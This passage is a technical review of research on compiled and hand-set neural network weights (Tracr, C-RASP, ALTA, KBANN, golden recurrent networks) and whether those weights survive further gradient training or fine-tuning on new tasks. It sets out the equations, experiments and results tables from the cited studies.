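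Lindner and colleagues also applied gradient descent to compiled networks, but only to train a single matrix that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions. All the compiled weights stayed frozen. The loss gave equal weight to the error in the output and the squared difference between each layer's output and that of the original network. The counting network shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 without losing accuracy. In an 8-dimensional version, tokens:x, is_x and frac_prevs mostly kept their own dimensions, while the dimensions for a, b and c, which do not affect the answer, disappeared.

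The result was different for a program that sorts numbers. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable that holds each number's position in the sorted list. The compiled network has a separate dimension for each possible position, while the compressed one appeared to encode the position as a single number. Training had thus changed an internal representation in a way that accuracy alone would not have revealed, even though every compiled weight was frozen and the loss penalised such changes.

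### Later compilers

Softmax never gives a position exactly zero attention, so Tracr can only approximate RASP's patterns. Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, avoid the approximation by restricting the language. A program in their variant, C-RASP, can count how many positions so far satisfy a condition, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine the results with logic, but it has no select operation with arbitrary conditions. Counting requires only uniform attention, which softmax computes exactly when all the scores are equal. Yang and Chiang prove that every C-RASP program compiles into a standard softmax transformer that works on inputs of any length.

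Their construction stores a count C at position i as C/(i + 1), because the start marker also takes a share of the attention. For the x's in "xacx", that gives 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5. It stores the negative of each value beside it, so every vector has a mean of zero and layer normalisation can only rescale it. To test for balanced brackets, a program checks that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal and that the closing ones are never ahead. Unlike the recurrent counter, this one has no carry-over weight that must equal exactly 1, but it does need both counts on the same scale. If training made one bracket weigh 1% more than the other, the error on a string of a hundred pairs would be one whole bracket.

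*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) adds loops, which RASP and C-RASP lack, by compiling programs to transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly. It also replaces Tracr's large lookup tables with sparse if–then rules. In its parity program, one rule sets a position's parity to 1 if the position is unfinished, its left neighbour has finished with parity 1, and its own bit is 0. The answer spreads one position to the right per layer, turning the bits 1, 0, 1 into the running parities 1, 1, 0. The compiled addition program got every sampled sum right for numbers of up to 50 digits. Another program solves SCAN, a benchmark in which commands such as "jump twice" must be translated into sequences of actions. That program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, but it compiles to fewer than 2,000 hidden units.

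One can also compile an interpreter once and supply programs as input. In 2023, *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* described a transformer with hand-set weights that, run in a loop, emulates a computer with a simple instruction set. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026), a post for the company Percepta, reports a transformer with seven layers and 36 dimensions that contains an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set to which C programs compile. The model writes out each step as tokens and looks back at earlier tokens where an ordinary computer would read its memory. According to the company, it executes millions of steps correctly and generates more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor. The post doesn't make clear whether the weights were trained or compiled. It says at one point that the model "learns" an interpreter, but it also describes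 machinery for compiling the weights.

The memory lookup shows how exact such weights have to be. Each attention head has two dimensions and picks the single highest-scoring position. An entry stored at index j has the key (2j, −j²), and a request for index i has the query (i, 1). (A circulating copy of the post lacks the minus sign, but the lookup needs it.) The score is

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

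which is highest when j = i. Now suppose that training made the first coordinate of every key 0.1% too large. The score would then peak at 1.001i, and the head would return the wrong entry from about index 500 onwards. Weight decay alone would preserve the proportions, but an uneven gradient step could cause this error. Tzamos suggests that compiled logic could one day become part of larger models without retraining the whole system. That is a proposal, and the interpreter he demonstrates runs on its own.

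Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, compile programs written in their own symbolic language and prove that the language can express any computation. They say they do not address how training produces networks with such abilities.

### Programs that training does not find

Parity is the clearest case of a function that people can write into a transformer but that training rarely finds in a general form. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) proves that transformers with hard attention cannot compute parity for all input lengths. Fixing a small fraction of the input bits in the right way can direct such a network's attention to them, so that it ignores almost all the others. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) avoided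 this limitation by using soft attention, and they worked out every weight by hand.

Let k be the number of ones in the string and n its length plus one, to allow for a marker at the front. In the first layer, a head whose query and key weights are all zero spreads its attention evenly and so computes k/n. The MLP at each position i then computes

[max(0, k − i − 1) − 2·max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1)] / n

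which is 1/n at position k and 0 at every other position. The network has thus flagged the position whose number equals the count, and only has to find out whether that position is odd or even. In the second layer, one head leans towards odd positions and another towards even ones, and the network subtracts what they read. For even n the result is

s = (−1)^(k+1) · 2 tanh(c) / n²

where c sets how strongly the heads lean. So s is positive when the number of ones is odd. Chiang and Cholak tested the network on strings of up to 1,000 bits, and its accuracy was perfect.

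The network gave the right answer every time, but with little confidence. With c = 1 and a string of 99 bits, s is about ±0.00015, and the output probability is 0.50004 or 0.49996. Cross-entropy training from these weights would therefore start with a loss near that of random guessing. Chiang and Cholak fix this by using layer normalisation to amplify s, but the loss still grows with string length unless the small constant that implementations add to the normalisation's divisor is zero.

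Plain gradient descent leaves the counting head's query and key weights at exactly zero, because each set is a factor in the other's gradient. After a slight disturbance, though, training can change them. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives a later three-layer construction that checks separately for strings with no ones.

When Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on parity, the networks did not learn it. (The networks that Hahn and Rofin trained did, but on strings of a single, fixed length.) Even a much simpler task caused trouble. Asked only whether the first bit was a 1, trained transformers sometimes failed on strings longer than those in training. If the first position's score exceeds all the others by c, its share of the attention is

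e^c / (e^c + n − 1)

When one position's attention score is 5 higher than each of the others, softmax gives that position 89% of the attention in a sequence of n = 20 positions but only 7% at n = 2,000. Multiplying the scores by log n helped. For the same reason, a compiled attention pattern whose score gap has shrunk may still work at the training lengths but fail on longer sequences.

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) propose a rule for predicting which algorithms training will find. They define RASP-L, a subset of RASP without loops or branches, and conjecture that a transformer trained from scratch is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a single transformer can solve the task at all lengths, the solution can be written in RASP-L, and the training data are diverse enough to rule out any shorter program that fits them but fails elsewhere.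 Counting from one number to another meets these conditions, and a transformer trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers did it almost perfectly at length 100. Parity and addition have no known RASP-L program in their usual form. When Zhou and colleagues changed the format of the input and the intermediate steps so that such a program existed, the trained networks generalised on both tasks.

The conjecture is presented as a prediction about behaviour, not as a claim that trained weights resemble compiled ones. It also concerns training from random weights, so it does not imply that training would leave a compiled program intact, though the fact that training finds the program by itself may suggest this.

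Changing the architecture also narrows the gap. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) trained transformers that repeat the same layers, with the number of repetitions depending on the problem. They outperformed the baselines on longer inputs for copying, parity and addition.

ALTA's parity experiments show that a loop alone is not enough for a trained transformer to generalise reliably to longer strings. The compiled programs were perfect on strings of 21 to 40 bits. Shaw and colleagues also trained transformers in the ordinary way on strings of up to 20 bits. These handled some longer strings but failed on those with more ones than any training example. A program that counts the ones in a single layer and looks up the total in a table ending at 20 would behave the same way. That program needs 31 rules. The step-by-step program needs only 7, fits the same training data and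 works at every length, but takes many more layers to run. In this setting, training seems to have favoured fewer layers over fewer rules. On SCAN, trained networks with up to 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers also generalised poorly.

To test whether more guidance would help, Shaw and colleagues compiled the attention weights and trained the MLP to reproduce every intermediate value of a program. The resulting model generalised to all the test lengths when the program used relative positions, but failed beyond the training lengths when it used absolute positions, because the training data didn't cover what to do at position 21.

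Shaw and colleagues explain this using the idea of a minimal set of rules, which also matters for compiled weights already in place. A set of rules is *minimal* for some training data if removing any rule, or any condition from a rule, would change an answer on those data. They prove that the compiled MLP weights are a strict coordinate-wise local optimum if and only if the rules are minimal. At such an optimum, any small change to a single weight increases the loss. This loss compares the MLP's outputs with the program's at every step and adds a penalty on the size of the weights.

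Suppose someone extends the parity program's lookup table to 40 and then continues training on strings with at most 20 ones. The data do not affect the entries from 21 to 40, so the weight penalty can shrink them without increasing the training error. The entries up to 20 stay near their compiled values. This protection is limited, because ordinary training compares only final outputs, and because weights that are optimal when each is varied alone may not be optimal when several change together.

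## Training onward from hand-set rules on the same task

Correct rules written into a network's weights should have their best chance of surviving when the network is then trained on the task they describe. Researchers have run this experiment since about 1990, first with approximately correct rules and later with networks that already solved the task exactly.

### Rules as weights

The knowledge-based networks of the 1990s came from a method called KBANN, developed at the University of Wisconsin. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, give the full recipe. Each rule becomes a unit with the output

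1 / (1 + e^−(input − bias))

Each condition that must hold feeds the unit through a link of weight ω, and each that must not hold through a link of weight −ω. For a rule with P positive conditions, the bias is (P − ½)ω, which is subtracted from the unit's input. Towell and Shavlik usually set ω to 4, so a rule with three positive conditions has a bias of 10. When all three hold, the links supply 12, leaving a net input of 2 and an output of 0.88. When one fails, they supply 8, leaving a net input of −2 and an output of 0.12. If several rules lead to the same conclusion, another unit with a bias of ω/2 switches on when any of their units does.

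This encoding tolerates drift. Any one of the three weights can move between 2 and 6, with the rest fixed, and the unit's output still exceeds one half only when all three conditions hold. The bias can move between 8 and 12. The recurrent counter, by contrast, needs a carry-over weight of exactly 1. Beyond those limits the unit computes a different rule, often a sensible one. With a bias of 6, for example, "all three conditions" becomes "at least two of the three". The margins are smaller where one rule feeds another. If three conditions each arrive as 0.88 instead of 1, their weighted sum is 10.6, which exceeds the bias of 10 by only 0.6 instead of 2.

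Towell and Shavlik add input features that the rules omit, along with any spare hidden units, and connect each level to the next with zero-weight links. Training can therefore change the rules or learn connections that bypass them.

Towell and Shavlik also had to change the loss, using cross-entropy instead of squared error. A network built from rules starts out confident even where the rules are wrong, and with squared error a confident mistake produces very little gradient. If a unit's output is 0.99 and should be 0, the gradient on its input is about 0.01 with squared error but 0.99 with cross-entropy. Squared error would have made wrong rules hard to correct, much as saturation makes an attention pattern hard to change.

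The paper also describes an optional penalty on leaving the original weights w₀:

λ Σ (w − w₀)² / (1 + (w − w₀)²)

The penalty is λ/2 for a weight that moves by 1 and only 0.99λ for one that moves by 10. It therefore favours a few large revisions over many moderate ones, which keeps the trained network easier to interpret. None of the experiments in the paper used this penalty, so the inserted rules had no protection beyond their starting position.

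### Roughly correct rules about DNA

The first test was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that come before genes, in sequences 57 letters long. The 14 rules came from the biological literature and required so many exact matches that they recognised none of the 53 promoters among the 106 examples. The second test was to find splice junctions, the boundaries of segments that a cell cuts out when it makes a protein. The 23 rules for this test classified 61% of the examples correctly, mostly by labelling them as neither type of boundary. They found 40% of one type and 3% of the other.

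Towell and Shavlik compared KBANN with ordinary networks trained by the same method but without rules. When training examples were few, KBANN's error rate on new sequences was about 20 percentage points lower for both promoters and splice junctions. On promoters, KBANN needed about 15 examples to come within five points of its final error rate, while the ordinary network needed more than 50. With all the training data, KBANN's error rate was still about four points lower on promoters but two points higher on splice junctions.

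Part of the advantage might have come from the network's layout rather than the rules' weights. To check, Towell and Shavlik copied each promoter network, kept its connections, and replaced the rule-based weights and biases with random values near zero. Over 110 repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation, the copies generalised worse than the originals, so the hand-set values still made a difference after training. The rules may not have survived, though, because a good starting point can lead training to a good solution even if every rule changes.

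The trained networks cannot still have been following the promoter rules as originally written. Those rules reject every promoter, whereas the trained networks generally fitted their training examples perfectly. Lowering the biases, so that a rule requires most of its conditions instead of all of them, could have been enough to produce this change, though accuracy figures can't confirm that.

On splice junctions, the rules may have hurt performance by persisting through training. Towell and Shavlik suggest two reasons for the poorer result with plentiful data: the rules were sparse, and they may have kept the network from reaching a very different solution. The researchers also froze the units in this network that defined shorthand, such as Y for "C or T", so training could revise the rules but not those definitions.

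KBANN also benefited from rule sets that contained a lot of incorrect information. Training must have stopped the wrong rules from determining the answer, but it could have done so by correcting them, bypassing them, or learning something that outweighed them.

### Reading the rules back out

Rule extraction, which translates a trained network back into rules, can help distinguish these cases. *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences* (Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik, 1990) describes training as adjusting the inserted theory until it classifies the sequences properly. *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell, Craven and Shavlik, 1991) presents a method that includes extracting rules after training. The 1994 paper, however, treats extraction as an optional last step outside its scope, so it reports accuracy but not which rules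 survived.

Omlin and Giles addressed that question in recurrent networks and reported that training kept the correct rules and corrected the wrong ones. This is the most favourable result in the early literature, and it fits the arithmetic above, since weights can change a lot before an all-or-nothing rule does. For the same reason, extracting the rules can fail to reveal large changes in the weights. In the three-condition unit, extraction could return the same rule whether a weight was 2.5 or 5.5. It is the right test for a rule of this kind, but it could miss the small errors that ruin a counter.

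### Starting from an exact counter

El-Naggar and colleagues also trained their single ReLU cell from weights that already met the conditions for exact counting, with +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. After every symbol, an output unit indicated whether any brackets were still open. Before training, the network classified every test string correctly, including strings of 2,000 brackets.

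The researchers then trained it for 30 epochs with Adam at a step size of 0.01, on 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 brackets. They ran each set-up ten times, except for random starts with squared error, which they ran 35 times, and kept the version with the lowest validation loss from each run. A string counted as correct only if the network was right at every symbol, and the averages cover only the runs that El-Naggar and colleagues judged to have converged:

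| Start and loss | 2–50 brackets | 52–100 brackets | 1,000 brackets | Average first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, before training | 100% | 100% | 100% | none |
| Exact, squared error | 94.4% | 76.1% | 1.2% | symbol 905 |
| Exact, squared error, trainable bias | 83.6% | 42.9% | 0% | symbol 757 |
| Exact, cross-entropy | 100% | 95.5% | 2.9% | symbol 844 |
| Exact, cross-entropy, trainable bias | 90.4% | 72.2% | 0% | symbol 703 |
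| Random, squared error | 90.5% | 62.4% | 0.4% | symbol 846 |
| Random, cross-entropy | 97.3% | 83.9% | 8.3% | symbol 848 |

At 1,000 brackets, the networks that started with a perfect counter did no better than those that started with random weights. But without a trainable bias, all ten runs that started with the counter converged under either loss, compared with 12 of 35 random starts with squared error and 6 of 10 with cross-entropy.

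A small change to the counter may have caused the collapse at 1,000 brackets. The output unit originally treated a count above one half as "still open". If an opening bracket came to weigh 0.1% more than a closing one, 500 balanced pairs would leave a count of one half, right at that threshold. On a string of 50 brackets, the mismatch would have to reach 2% to have the same effect. A network can therefore keep a recognisable counter that works at the training lengths and still fail on almost every very long string.

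The researchers dropped runs in which the loss did not fall substantially below its starting value. A run that began at the exact counter and stayed there could be dropped for this reason. This could have affected the results for the two set-ups with a trainable bias, which lost two and three runs out of ten, but not the two without a trainable bias.

A second experiment used strings with many unmatched closing brackets. A ReLU cell cannot fall below zero, so the count usually stayed low in these strings, averaging 0.7 on strings of 1,000 brackets, against 27 on balanced strings. Networks that started from the exact hand-set weights, then trained and tested on these easier strings, scored at least 99.7% on average at that length. The same networks averaged between 0 and 7% on balanced strings of that length, so most of the damage from training did not show up in the easier test.

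### A hand-built LSTM and its loss surface

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, built a golden network for the language aⁿbⁿ, whose strings are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The network is an LSTM with three memory cells. One cell adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b, and weights and biases of 127 or more saturate the gates so that the count doesn't leak. The network predicted every predictable symbol correctly up to n = 1,500.

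For comparison, they trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations. The best one was trained on strings up to n = 21 and first failed at n = 73, where it began to accept strings with one b too few. It got 77.3% of the predictable symbols right across the whole test range. On the training data, though, the golden network and the trained one had the same cross-entropy to three digits, 0.358, so the loss does little to keep a network at the exact solution during training.

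Lan and colleagues mapped the loss around the golden network by moving its weights in two random directions, but they did not train it further. They did this with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, and with an L2 penalty, which penalizes the sum of their squares. In both cases, the lowest loss on the map was not at the golden network.

The strength of the penalties limits what one can conclude from this. With L2 at λ = 0.1, the lowest penalised loss near the golden network was about 37,000, roughly 100,000 times the cross-entropy, so the penalty dominated the map and would have pulled any network with weights of 127 towards smaller weights. Some of that shrinkage would be harmless. By the leakage formula for the linear counter, the forget gate's bias could fall from 127 to about 16 and the count would still be off by only 0.25 after 1,500 a's and 1,500 b's. It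 would take a training run to find out whether gradient descent would stop there or continue until the counter failed.

### Gradient descent from golden networks

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, carried out such runs. Their recurrent networks predict the next symbol, and a golden network has to match the true probability of every symbol as well as rank the right one first. They trained three golden networks with Adam for 1,000 epochs, using no penalty, L1, or L2 with λ = 1, and one random seed. The third task, Dyck-1, consists of balanced brackets of a single type. The table gives the gap between each network's cross-entropy on test strings and the best possible value:

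| Task | Golden network | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Dyck-1 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Every gap grew. Abudy and colleagues write that under standard training such networks are "actively pushed away" from perfect starting points. The networks did move away, but the phrase suggests more damage than these runs show.

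Their figures for aⁿbⁿ without a penalty suggest that training may have changed the network very little. In this grammar, each a has a 0.3 probability of being the last. This is the only uncertainty, because an exact counter can predict everything after the first b. The golden network's training score of about 1,532 bits corresponds to 500 strings in which the a's ran slightly long, stopping with probability 0.28. If training had changed that one output probability from 0.30 to 0.28 and left the counter alone, the training score would have fallen to 1,529.1 bits, with a test gap of 0.17%. Gradient descent ended at 1,529.5 bits and a gap of 0.2%. The match doesn't prove that the counter was intact, but refitting a single probability to the sample would explain nearly the whole change.

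Overfitting does not explain the penalised runs on Dyck-1, where both penalties also raised the cross-entropy on the training strings by a little over 1%. The penalty, which is strong at λ = 1, had pulled these networks away from a solution that fitted the data better.

The test could also have missed damage, because it weights each string by its probability in the grammar. The aⁿbⁿ strings with n of 50 or more have a combined probability of about 3 in 100 million, so a counter that failed on all of them would hardly change the score. The Dyck-1 test contains no string longer than ten brackets. For long strings, the accuracy figures from El-Naggar and colleagues are better evidence.

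Abudy and colleagues used a step size of 10⁻⁴, a hundredth of the one in the bracket-counting experiment. If each epoch was a single step, no weight can have moved much further than 0.1. The drift might have grown with more training, and we can't tell from these runs where it would have ended.

### Counting the bits in a weight

Abudy and colleagues also measured how many bits it takes to write down the weights. On aⁿbⁿ without a penalty, the number of bits rose from 274 to 5,524, while the sum of the absolute weights rose only from 56.9 to 57.9. In all nine runs, both that sum and the sum of squared weights changed by less than 4%. Larger changes to individual weights could cancel out in these totals, but the encoding itself is a simpler explanation for the jump in bits.

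The code stores each weight as a fraction. In the version Lan and colleagues describe, 2/5 takes 13 bits: one for the sign, five for the 2 and seven for the 5. If training moves the weight from 0.4 to 0.401, the fraction becomes 401/1000 and takes 41 bits. People tend to choose round numbers, and gradient descent doesn't preserve them. Tiny weight changes can therefore increase the encoded length twentyfold while barely changing the function.

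This encoding belongs to an objective called *minimum description length*, or MDL, which both groups favour. Training would minimise

|H| + |D:H|

where |H| is the number of bits needed to describe the network and |D:H| is the number needed to describe the data with the network's help. The second term is the usual cross-entropy. The first makes every extra bit of precision in a weight pay for itself by shortening the description of the data. L1 and L2 do not do this, because a very small number can still have many digits.

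Gradient descent can't minimise this objective, because the code length jumps from one fraction to the next and so has no useful slope. Abudy and colleagues used a *genetic algorithm* instead. It repeatedly compares two networks, discards the worse one, and replaces it with a randomly altered copy of the better one. In the experiment closest to ordinary training, every network in the population began as a copy of the golden one, and the search could change only weights and biases. The test gaps were:

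| Task | No penalty | L1 | L2 | MDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Dyck-1 | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Dyck-2 (two types of bracket) | 19.5% | 2.8% | 11.2% | 0.0% |
| Nested additions | 21.3% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| Toy English | 38.4% | 12.7% | 39.3% | 0.8% |

("No penalty" still included a cap on the network's description length, at three times that of the golden network.)

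The networks that only had to count performed almost as well after training as before. The others did much worse, except under MDL. Dyck-2 and the nested additions require a stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first, and the toy English contains nested clauses such as "dogs dogs chase sleep". The golden networks for these tasks use operations such as rounding down and taking remainders, so Abudy and colleagues could not include them in the gradient descent experiment.

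The largest percentages depend partly on how the researchers scored zero probabilities. Nearly all the damaged networks on the last three tasks gave zero probability to some correct symbol, which makes the cross-entropy infinite. The researchers replaced each zero with 10⁻¹⁰, so each such mistake adds 33 bits to the cross-entropy. In toy English without a penalty, the excess over the best possible score was 1.7 bits per string. One such mistake in about every twenty strings would account for all of it. The network had lost part of the grammar, but it may still have handled most sentences correctly.

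In another experiment, where the search could also add and remove units and connections, the toy English gap was 39.4% with no penalty, 21.0% with L2 and 2.0% with MDL. These figures are weaker evidence about whether hand-set weights survive, because the population contained one golden network among randomly generated ones and the winner may not have descended from it.

Training with MDL preserved the networks' function better than their weights. With the layout fixed, the description of the toy English network shrank from 870 bits to 552, while the gap rose to 0.8%. When the search could also change the layout, the description fell to 414 bits, but the resulting network gave zero probability to at least one valid symbol. Even on aⁿbⁿ, the network selected under MDL had the same description length as the golden one but a training score of 1,529.4 bits, about what we would expect if the search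 had refitted the stopping probability there too.

Abudy and colleagues suggest finding a differentiable approximation to MDL, and note that nobody has yet tested whether the approach helps transformers. If it worked with gradient descent, it would suit hand-set components well, because people usually write short numbers. But a number's code length doesn't depend on whether the number is right. Moving a weight from 0.4 to 0.401 adds 28 bits, so the change is worthwhile only if it saves more than 28 bits on the training data. A wrong weight that adds fewer bits than that to the data would be protected as much as a correct one.

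## Compiled or transplanted modules trained on a new task

In the experiments with counters and golden networks, the imposed component already computed what the task required. More often, a component is only partly relevant to the task, like an adder in a network that must also subtract. Training can then build on the component, leave it unused or replace it.

### From counting a's to counting b's

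In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used Tracr to compile a transformer that counts the a's in a string. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further on new data) to count the b's.

The compiled network has three blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP. It counts a's much as in the "xacx" example. The first MLP marks the a's, and the second block attends to the marked letters and recovers the count.

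In some of the training sets, the number of b's always exceeded the number of a's by the same amount q. The network could therefore use a shortcut on those sets and get every answer right by counting the a's and adding q, without looking at the b's. If q is 2, the shortcut gives 5 for any string with three a's, which is wrong if the string has four b's. Jain and colleagues varied the share of training strings that allowed the shortcut from none to all, and tested each network on strings with and without it.

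The compiled weights are so sparse that training was often unstable, with sudden spikes in the gradient, especially under adaptive optimisers. The researchers therefore added random noise to the weights, too little to affect accuracy, and used ordinary gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Training lasted 10,000 steps, with peak step sizes ranging from 0.0001 to 0.1.

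The attention maps depended on the step size and on whether the training strings allowed the shortcut. Without the shortcut, at a step size of 0.001, the network kept attending to the a's and did not learn to attend to the b's. At 0.01 it attended to both. At 0.1 training distorted the compiled pattern, and the network learned to count b's differently. When every training string allowed the shortcut, the network kept attending to the a's even at 0.1.

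Tracr's attention is saturated, so an attention pattern that persists through training is weak evidence that the network still uses the old count. The pattern can still change while the second block's weights stay the same, because that block will attend to b's as well as a's if training alters the first MLP to mark both. Continued attention to the a's therefore suggests that their marks have survived, but does not show whether the answer depends on those marks.

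The network trained at a step size of 0.01 without the shortcut gave the number of b's for 98.8% of the test strings in which the two counts varied independently, so its answer can't have depended much on the number of a's, although it still attended to them. Brief retraining on a's at a step size of only 0.0001 brought the old skill back, which suggests that the old computation was bypassed but largely intact. Retraining did not bring it back in the network trained at 0.1, even at a step size of 0.001, so the counter in that network was probably overwritten.

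The network's score on its old task, counting a's, cannot show whether the original counter survived, because the network could score zero with the counter intact. It gives only one answer, and the string does not specify which letter to count, so a network that has learned to count b's must get the number of a's wrong whenever the two counts differ.

### The wrapper

Jain and colleagues write the fine-tuned computation as

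g(f(x))

where f is the original capability and g is a transformation that training adds on top of it. Here f(x) is the number of a's and g adds q. They call the capability *strongly relevant* if g(f(x)) is correct for every input in the new task, and *weakly relevant* if it is correct only on the training data. When the capability is weakly relevant and g sits in a small, identifiable part of the network, g is a *wrapper*. In this case the counter has kept its computation but has been repurposed, since the network now uses the number of a's as a stand-in for the number of b's.

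If this account is right, removing the wrapper should expose the original counter. To find it, the researchers computed the gradient of the loss on the *old* task and looked for the weights with the largest product of weight and gradient. Setting a weight w to zero changes that loss by approximately

−w · ∂L/∂w

so a large positive product predicts a large improvement at counting a's. In compiled networks trained with the shortcut, removing a single weight raised accuracy at counting a's by more than 60 percentage points. One weight is a plausible size for this wrapper, because if the network stores the count as a number, a single weight on an input that is always 1 can add q.

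A search for the weight whose removal most improves an old skill could find an improvement by chance, but the same search found no comparable gain in networks trained without the shortcut. The pruned network also still gave a range of answers, which rules out the possibility that it scored well by repeating one answer. Because pruning intervenes on the network, this result is better evidence for an intact counter than the attention maps are.

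### When the old program really helps

A second compiled program found the fifth-largest letter in a string. For each letter, it counted how many others ranked above it, and picked the one with four above it. It was then trained to find the letter at a different rank. The ordering in the first block is strongly relevant to this task, because the last block only has to read a different entry. The shortcut here was to shift the old answer by a fixed distance in the alphabet.

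The table shows accuracy on the new task for both programs, tested on strings where the shortcut does not work:

| Peak step size | Counting, trained without shortcut | Counting, shortcut in all training strings | Ranking, trained without shortcut | Ranking, shortcut in all training strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 0.7% | 99.3% | 37.8% |
| 0.01 | 98.8% | 0.2% | 52.6% | 14.4% |
| 0.001 | 27.2% | 2.2% | 28.5% | 14.0% |
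| 0.0001 | 28.7% | 0.2% | 91.1% | 88.6% |

With counting, networks trained with small steps learned the shortcut but not the new task. When all the training strings allowed the shortcut, accuracy on test strings that also allowed it was at least 94% at every step size. Even when only half of the training strings allowed it and the rest contradicted it, the network trained with a step size of 0.001 scored 90.9% on test strings that allowed the shortcut and 2.3% on the others. Steps of that size were apparently too small for the network to develop a counter for b's in the time available.

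In the ranking experiment, the network trained at the smallest learning rate, 0.0001, kept the compiled ordering and changed only the reading step, according to Jain and colleagues. Every training string could also be solved with a shortcut, shifting the old answer along the alphabet, but the network mostly learned to read another rank instead. It was right 88.6% of the time on strings where the shortcut didn't work. This is the study's clearest case of a compiled computation that was both preserved and used, apparently because it was relevant to the new task.

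All the larger step sizes distorted the ordering. The researchers say this led to poor performance on the new task, but they report 99.3% accuracy at a step size of 0.1. Probably the two middle step sizes damaged the program without changing the network enough to replace it, while the largest produced a substitute. The substitute was less general. On strings with the shortcut, which were not in its training data, the network trained at 0.1 was right 34.5% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the one trained at 0.0001.

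These step sizes don't carry over to other networks. A compiled network has no earlier training run to compare them with, so what counts as "small" is a rule of thumb. Most language models also train with Adam-type optimisers, which protect saturated attention less. The paper's general claim that fine-tuning rarely alters underlying capabilities concerns step sizes well below those of the original training. The compiled networks trained at 0.1 show what can happen outside that range.

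### The same skill learned from data

Most of the study concerns transformers that learned to count from examples. The researchers generated strings from a formal grammar and trained networks of about 3 million weights on five kinds of task. Tokens at the start of each string indicated what to count or find. They then fine-tuned each network to count only b's, sometimes on strings that always had one more b than a.

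In the study's best-known pruning result, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's. This was shown in networks that had learned the skill from grammar data, not in compiled networks, and it held when the networks had hardly ever practised counting b's before fine-tuning and the fine-tuning steps were small. For compiled networks, the evidence is the single-weight result above and similar tests on a few weights or neurons.

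The learned networks also show how much the length of training matters. One set had practised on a's 90% of the time and on b's 10% of the time, and could count both almost perfectly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on b's at a peak step size of 10⁻⁵. On test strings without the shortcut, accuracy changed as follows:

| Fine-tuning data | Letter | Before | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
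|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut | a | 100% | 100% | 85.3% |
| No shortcut | b | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Shortcut in every string | a | 100% | 98.5% | 13.5% |
| Shortcut in every string | b | 99.9% | 58.3% | 3.6% |

The last row is surprising because this network could already count b's and the fine-tuning data never contradicted that skill. Yet after 10,000 steps it almost always got the number of b's wrong unless the shortcut applied. So training can damage a relevant skill even when that skill already gives the right answers on the training data. To a designer checking after 1,000 steps, the counter for a's would have looked almost untouched.

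A computation can remain in a network even when accuracy falls. In most conditions, linear probes could still recover the number of a's from the fine-tuned networks, with a clear drop only when the original skill was weakly relevant and the steps were larger. Jain and colleagues also retrained the networks on a's (*reverse fine-tuning*). Networks that had been trained on both letters regained the skill within 100 to 1,000 steps. Those that had hardly been trained on b's took about 3,000, compared with 4,500 for a network that had started out counting b's and had to learn a's. That last advantage is modest, and quick relearning alone can't show whether the counter was intact or damaged but easy to repair.

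### A transplanted adder

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained small transformers to add numbers and worked out how the models did it. They then inserted some of the trained weights into larger networks that had to learn both addition and subtraction. The researchers didn't write these weights by hand, but they understood unusually well what the weights computed.

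The networks output their answers from left to right, so they must compute any carry from the right before they produce the first digit. They classify each pair of digits by its sum. A sum of 10 or more produces a carry, 8 or less does not, and 9 does only if a carry arrives from the right. When a pair sums to 9, the network uses the result from the next pair to the right. In 555 + 448, the hundreds and the tens both sum to 9, so the first digit of 1003 depends on the units.

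Subtraction has the same structure as addition. A pair of digits needs to borrow if the upper digit is smaller and does not if it is larger. If the digits are equal, the answer depends on the pair to the right. Much of the adder should therefore be useful. Negative answers are harder because the network has to subtract the upper number from the lower one. For example, 325 − 329 = −004, but ordinary subtraction with borrowing would give the digits 996.

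The researchers copied the adder into the first two layers and first three attention heads of a new network, then trained all the weights on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. They measured reuse by counting *nodes*, each of which is one attention head or MLP at one position in the text. Of 48 inserted nodes, the trained network used 42 for addition, 40 for subtraction with a positive answer and 29 for subtraction with a negative answer. According to an earlier account of the work, the network mostly used the inserted heads and left many of the spare ones unused.

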